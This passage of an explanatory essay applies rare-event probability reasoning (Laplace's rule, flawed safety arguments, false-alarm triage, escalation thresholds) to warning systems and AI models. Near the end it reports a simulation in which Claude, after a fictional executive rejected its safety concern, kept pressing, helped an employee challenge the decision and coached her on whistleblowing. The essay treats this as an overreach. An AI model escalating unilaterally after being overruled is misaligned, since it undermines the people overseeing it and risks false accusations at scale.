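Laplace's rule of succession turns a record with no events into a probability above zero. If something has happened s times in n comparable cases, the rule puts the chance that it happens in the next case at:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

If every possible nightly rate from 0 to 100 per cent seemed equally plausible at the start, then by Bayes' rule the probability of an event on the next night, after 1,000 quiet nights, is 1/1,002.

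The starting assumption is a poor one for catastrophes. Under the rule, a new warning centre with no record would put the chance of an attack on its first night at 50 per cent. An analyst who ignores the base rate uses the same even odds. The estimate would fall to one in a million only after about a million quiet nights.

The result also depends on what counts as a case. None of NORAD's 147 possible threats was an attack, so the rule gives the next one a probability of 1/149. At a hundred such threats a year, the rule implies a 40 per cent chance of a real attack within the year. It gives about 5 per cent if the cases are instead the roughly twenty years in which both superpowers had had long-range missiles. Neither calculation uses what people knew about Soviet intentions.

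An analyst can include such knowledge by replacing the 1 and the 2 with other counts of imaginary cases. If the prior knowledge is worth about as much as observing one event in 100,000 nights, the formula becomes (s + 1) / (n + 100,000), and 1,000 quiet nights barely change the estimate. Choosing the imaginary cases is a judgment, but the choice is visible, so others can dispute it.

Laplace's rule is more useful for false-alarm rates, which are usually much higher than base rates. For a sensor with no false alarms in 1,000 quiet nights, the rule gives a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent instead of zero. An alarm from that sensor then has a likelihood ratio of at most about 1,000, which avoids the infinite ratios that Vitali and Banaji got from their models.

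### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Some rare events have no useful record but do have a theory, from which experts can calculate a probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a calculation gives the probability of the event only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is:

P(event) = P(event if sound) × P(sound) + P(event if flawed) × P(flawed)

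Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. Suppose also that if the argument is flawed, the catastrophe has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, to the total risk. This is a thousand times larger than the report's own figure, so nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

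A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in 1 to 2 per cent of drug administrations, even though the calculation is simple and a life is at stake. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction.

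Their main case is the safety of particle colliders. A study for an American collider put the chance of creating a form of matter that would consume the Earth at less than 2 in a billion a year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each would give the whole argument about a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed. The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a flaw after the collider had run for five years. The study had treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but nobody would have been alive to observe its destruction. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion, so an argument can be flawed and still reach a true conclusion.

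Ord and colleagues argue that when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. They were answering the objection that a flaw could just as well mean that the risk is smaller than the report claims. They also apply the argument to themselves and conclude that even if they are 90 per cent likely to be wrong, the one-in-a-billion estimate should rise to about one in ten million.

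Ord and colleagues admit that the hardest number to estimate is the probability of the event if the argument is flawed. If it is 1 in 1,000, the total probability is one in a million, but if it is one in a million, the total is only two in a billion. A reasonable choice is the probability one would have given before reading the report, but that again raises the problem of choosing a reference class. Ord and colleagues' argument is strongest against absurdly small figures. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies it to a physicist's remark that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider was below 1 in 10^40, a level of confidence that no human argument can support.

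Finding arguments that would fail for different reasons reduces the remaining risk. The Large Hadron Collider's safety case used three. The first is that any black holes the collider made should evaporate. The second is that if they don't evaporate, they should also be unable to lose their electric charge. They would have to lose it quickly to be dangerous, given that black holes made by cosmic rays are harmless. The third is that if they can lose their charge, either they would take longer than the planet's natural lifetime to consume the Earth, or black holes like them would already have destroyed dense stars that still exist.

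The same reasoning sets a floor on the probability a triage model should assign to an alarm. Suppose a model estimates a one-in-a-billion chance that an alarm is real, but it misreads 1 report in 1,000, and 1 in 1,000 of the alarms it receives is real. If misreadings are unrelated to whether an alarm is real, the probability cannot be much below one in a million. That floor is far below a 1-in-10,000 escalation threshold, so it does not force the model to escalate everything, as the 1 per cent minimum used by some forecasting bots would.

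### Drills, hoaxes and tests

Very high probabilities have the same weakness, because the argument that nothing else could have caused the signal may also be flawed. The analyst has to list the other possible causes. In the false alarm of November 1979, the cause was training data that appeared on the live screens. The table gives invented figures for a display that shows a mass attack.

| Explanation | Chance on one night | Chance that it looks like this | Cases in 100 million nights |
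|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack | 1 in 1,000,000 | 90% | 90 |
| Sensor fault | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| Drill data on live screens | 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 9,000 |
| Hoax or intrusion | 1 in 1,000,000 | 50% | 50 |
| Unannounced test of staff | 1 in 50,000 | 90% | 1,800 |

An analyst who considers sensor faults as the only alternative to an attack will put the probability of an attack at 90 per cent, while one who considers the whole list of explanations will put it at 0.8 per cent. The difference comes entirely from the explanations the first analyst left out, and correcting the prior would not have added them.

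The analyst can also use the list to choose which check to make first. Suppose the office that runs drills and tests, which overlooks one in 100 of them, reports that none is under way. The probability of an attack rises to 35 per cent. The analyst then checks raw data from a separate sensor that misses one attack in 1,000. If it shows nothing, the probability drops to about 1 in 1,900. If it shows missiles, and would do so by mistake only once in 1,000 times, the probability rises to 99.8 per cent. But an intruder who controls both sensors could also produce that result, and allowing for this lowers the figure to 64 per cent. The two quick checks have ruled out most of the harmless explanations, but there is still a one in three chance that a launch would be a response to a hoax.

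The last row is especially relevant to language models because developers often test them with invented emergencies. A model that dismisses alarms as tests will also dismiss a real one. Checking an alarm takes little effort, so a model should do it even when it suspects a test, and let that suspicion affect only whether it takes more drastic steps.

### Whether a model should act alone

A model handling a company's documents may find what looks like fraud or a cover-up, with no record of how often such appearances are misleading. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, gives reasons for not acting alone in such a case. The model has limited context, someone may be deceiving it, and its errors can repeat at scale.

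The first two reasons concern the likelihood ratio. A payment that looks like a bribe in one email may have an ordinary explanation in a contract that the model never saw. And if people can plant evidence to provoke a reaction, the evidence will turn up more often when nothing is wrong. The third concerns the consequences. An employee who misjudges a situation makes one false accusation, but a model that makes the same mistake in 1 of every 10,000 reviews will make 1,000 false accusations in ten million reviews. The model can still tell the person in charge, since this is an easy way to check a suspicion and requires little evidence.

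It is harder to say what the model should do when that person dismisses the concern. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported on a simulation in which Anthropic was about to launch a model that seemed to have failed a safety test. Claude raised the problem, and a fictional Dario Amodei, the chief executive, reviewed the evidence and rejected it. Claude kept raising the problem, helped an employee challenge the decision, and coached her on whistleblowing.

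The rejection was perhaps not very strong evidence against the concern. If an executive who wants to launch would reject 95 per cent of mistaken concerns and 60 per cent of genuine ones, a rejection lowers the odds that a concern is genuine by only about a third, so Claude still had some reason to worry. But coaching a whistleblower is a much bigger step than repeating a concern, and Claude could not know whether the model had since passed a second test.

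### How low the bar should be

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the precautionary view that the larger the possible disaster, the less probable it needs to be before people take it seriously. One of its examples is the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned of danger without large trials to give them a probability. Its best argument is that waiting for a reliable frequency before acting is also a choice to do nothing, and for an unprecedented event that frequency may never be available.

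The escalation threshold, C / (C + L), seems to support this view, since it approaches zero as the loss L grows. The objection known as Pascal's mugging is that if a tiny probability of a vast loss is enough, anyone can demand action by describing a big enough disaster. Ord and colleagues answer a similar objection with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping it won't destroy the world, but not dropping it seems just as likely to, so the two risks cancel. The risks don't cancel for an anonymous bomb threat, because the threat does make a bomb slightly more likely.

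A better answer comes from the opposing view, that constant alarms destroy a warning system. Bulgakov and Turchin, like many security teams, worry about alert fatigue. If they are right, a needless escalation costs more than the time it takes. Let c be its direct cost, q the probability that a real event comes later, and d the amount by which one needless escalation lowers the chance that staff will act on that event's alarm. Then:

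C = c + dqL

A false alarm now does more harm the larger the disaster is, because it makes the disaster harder to stop. However large L becomes, the threshold never falls below dq / (1 + dq). If d is 1 in 1,000 and q is 10 per cent, that minimum is about 1 in 10,000, and a mugger who describes a disaster a million times worse cannot lower it.

So the disagreement is largely about d, the amount by which one false alarm reduces the chance of a response, which nobody has measured well. If d is only one in a million, the minimum is 1 in 10 million and the precautionary view is nearly right. d also depends on who receives the alarm. A commander woken by false alarms every night will probably start to doubt the alarms, but a program that compares warnings with raw sensor data applies the same check to the thousandth as to the first. That is a good argument for a very low threshold for automatic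 checks and a higher one for waking the commander.
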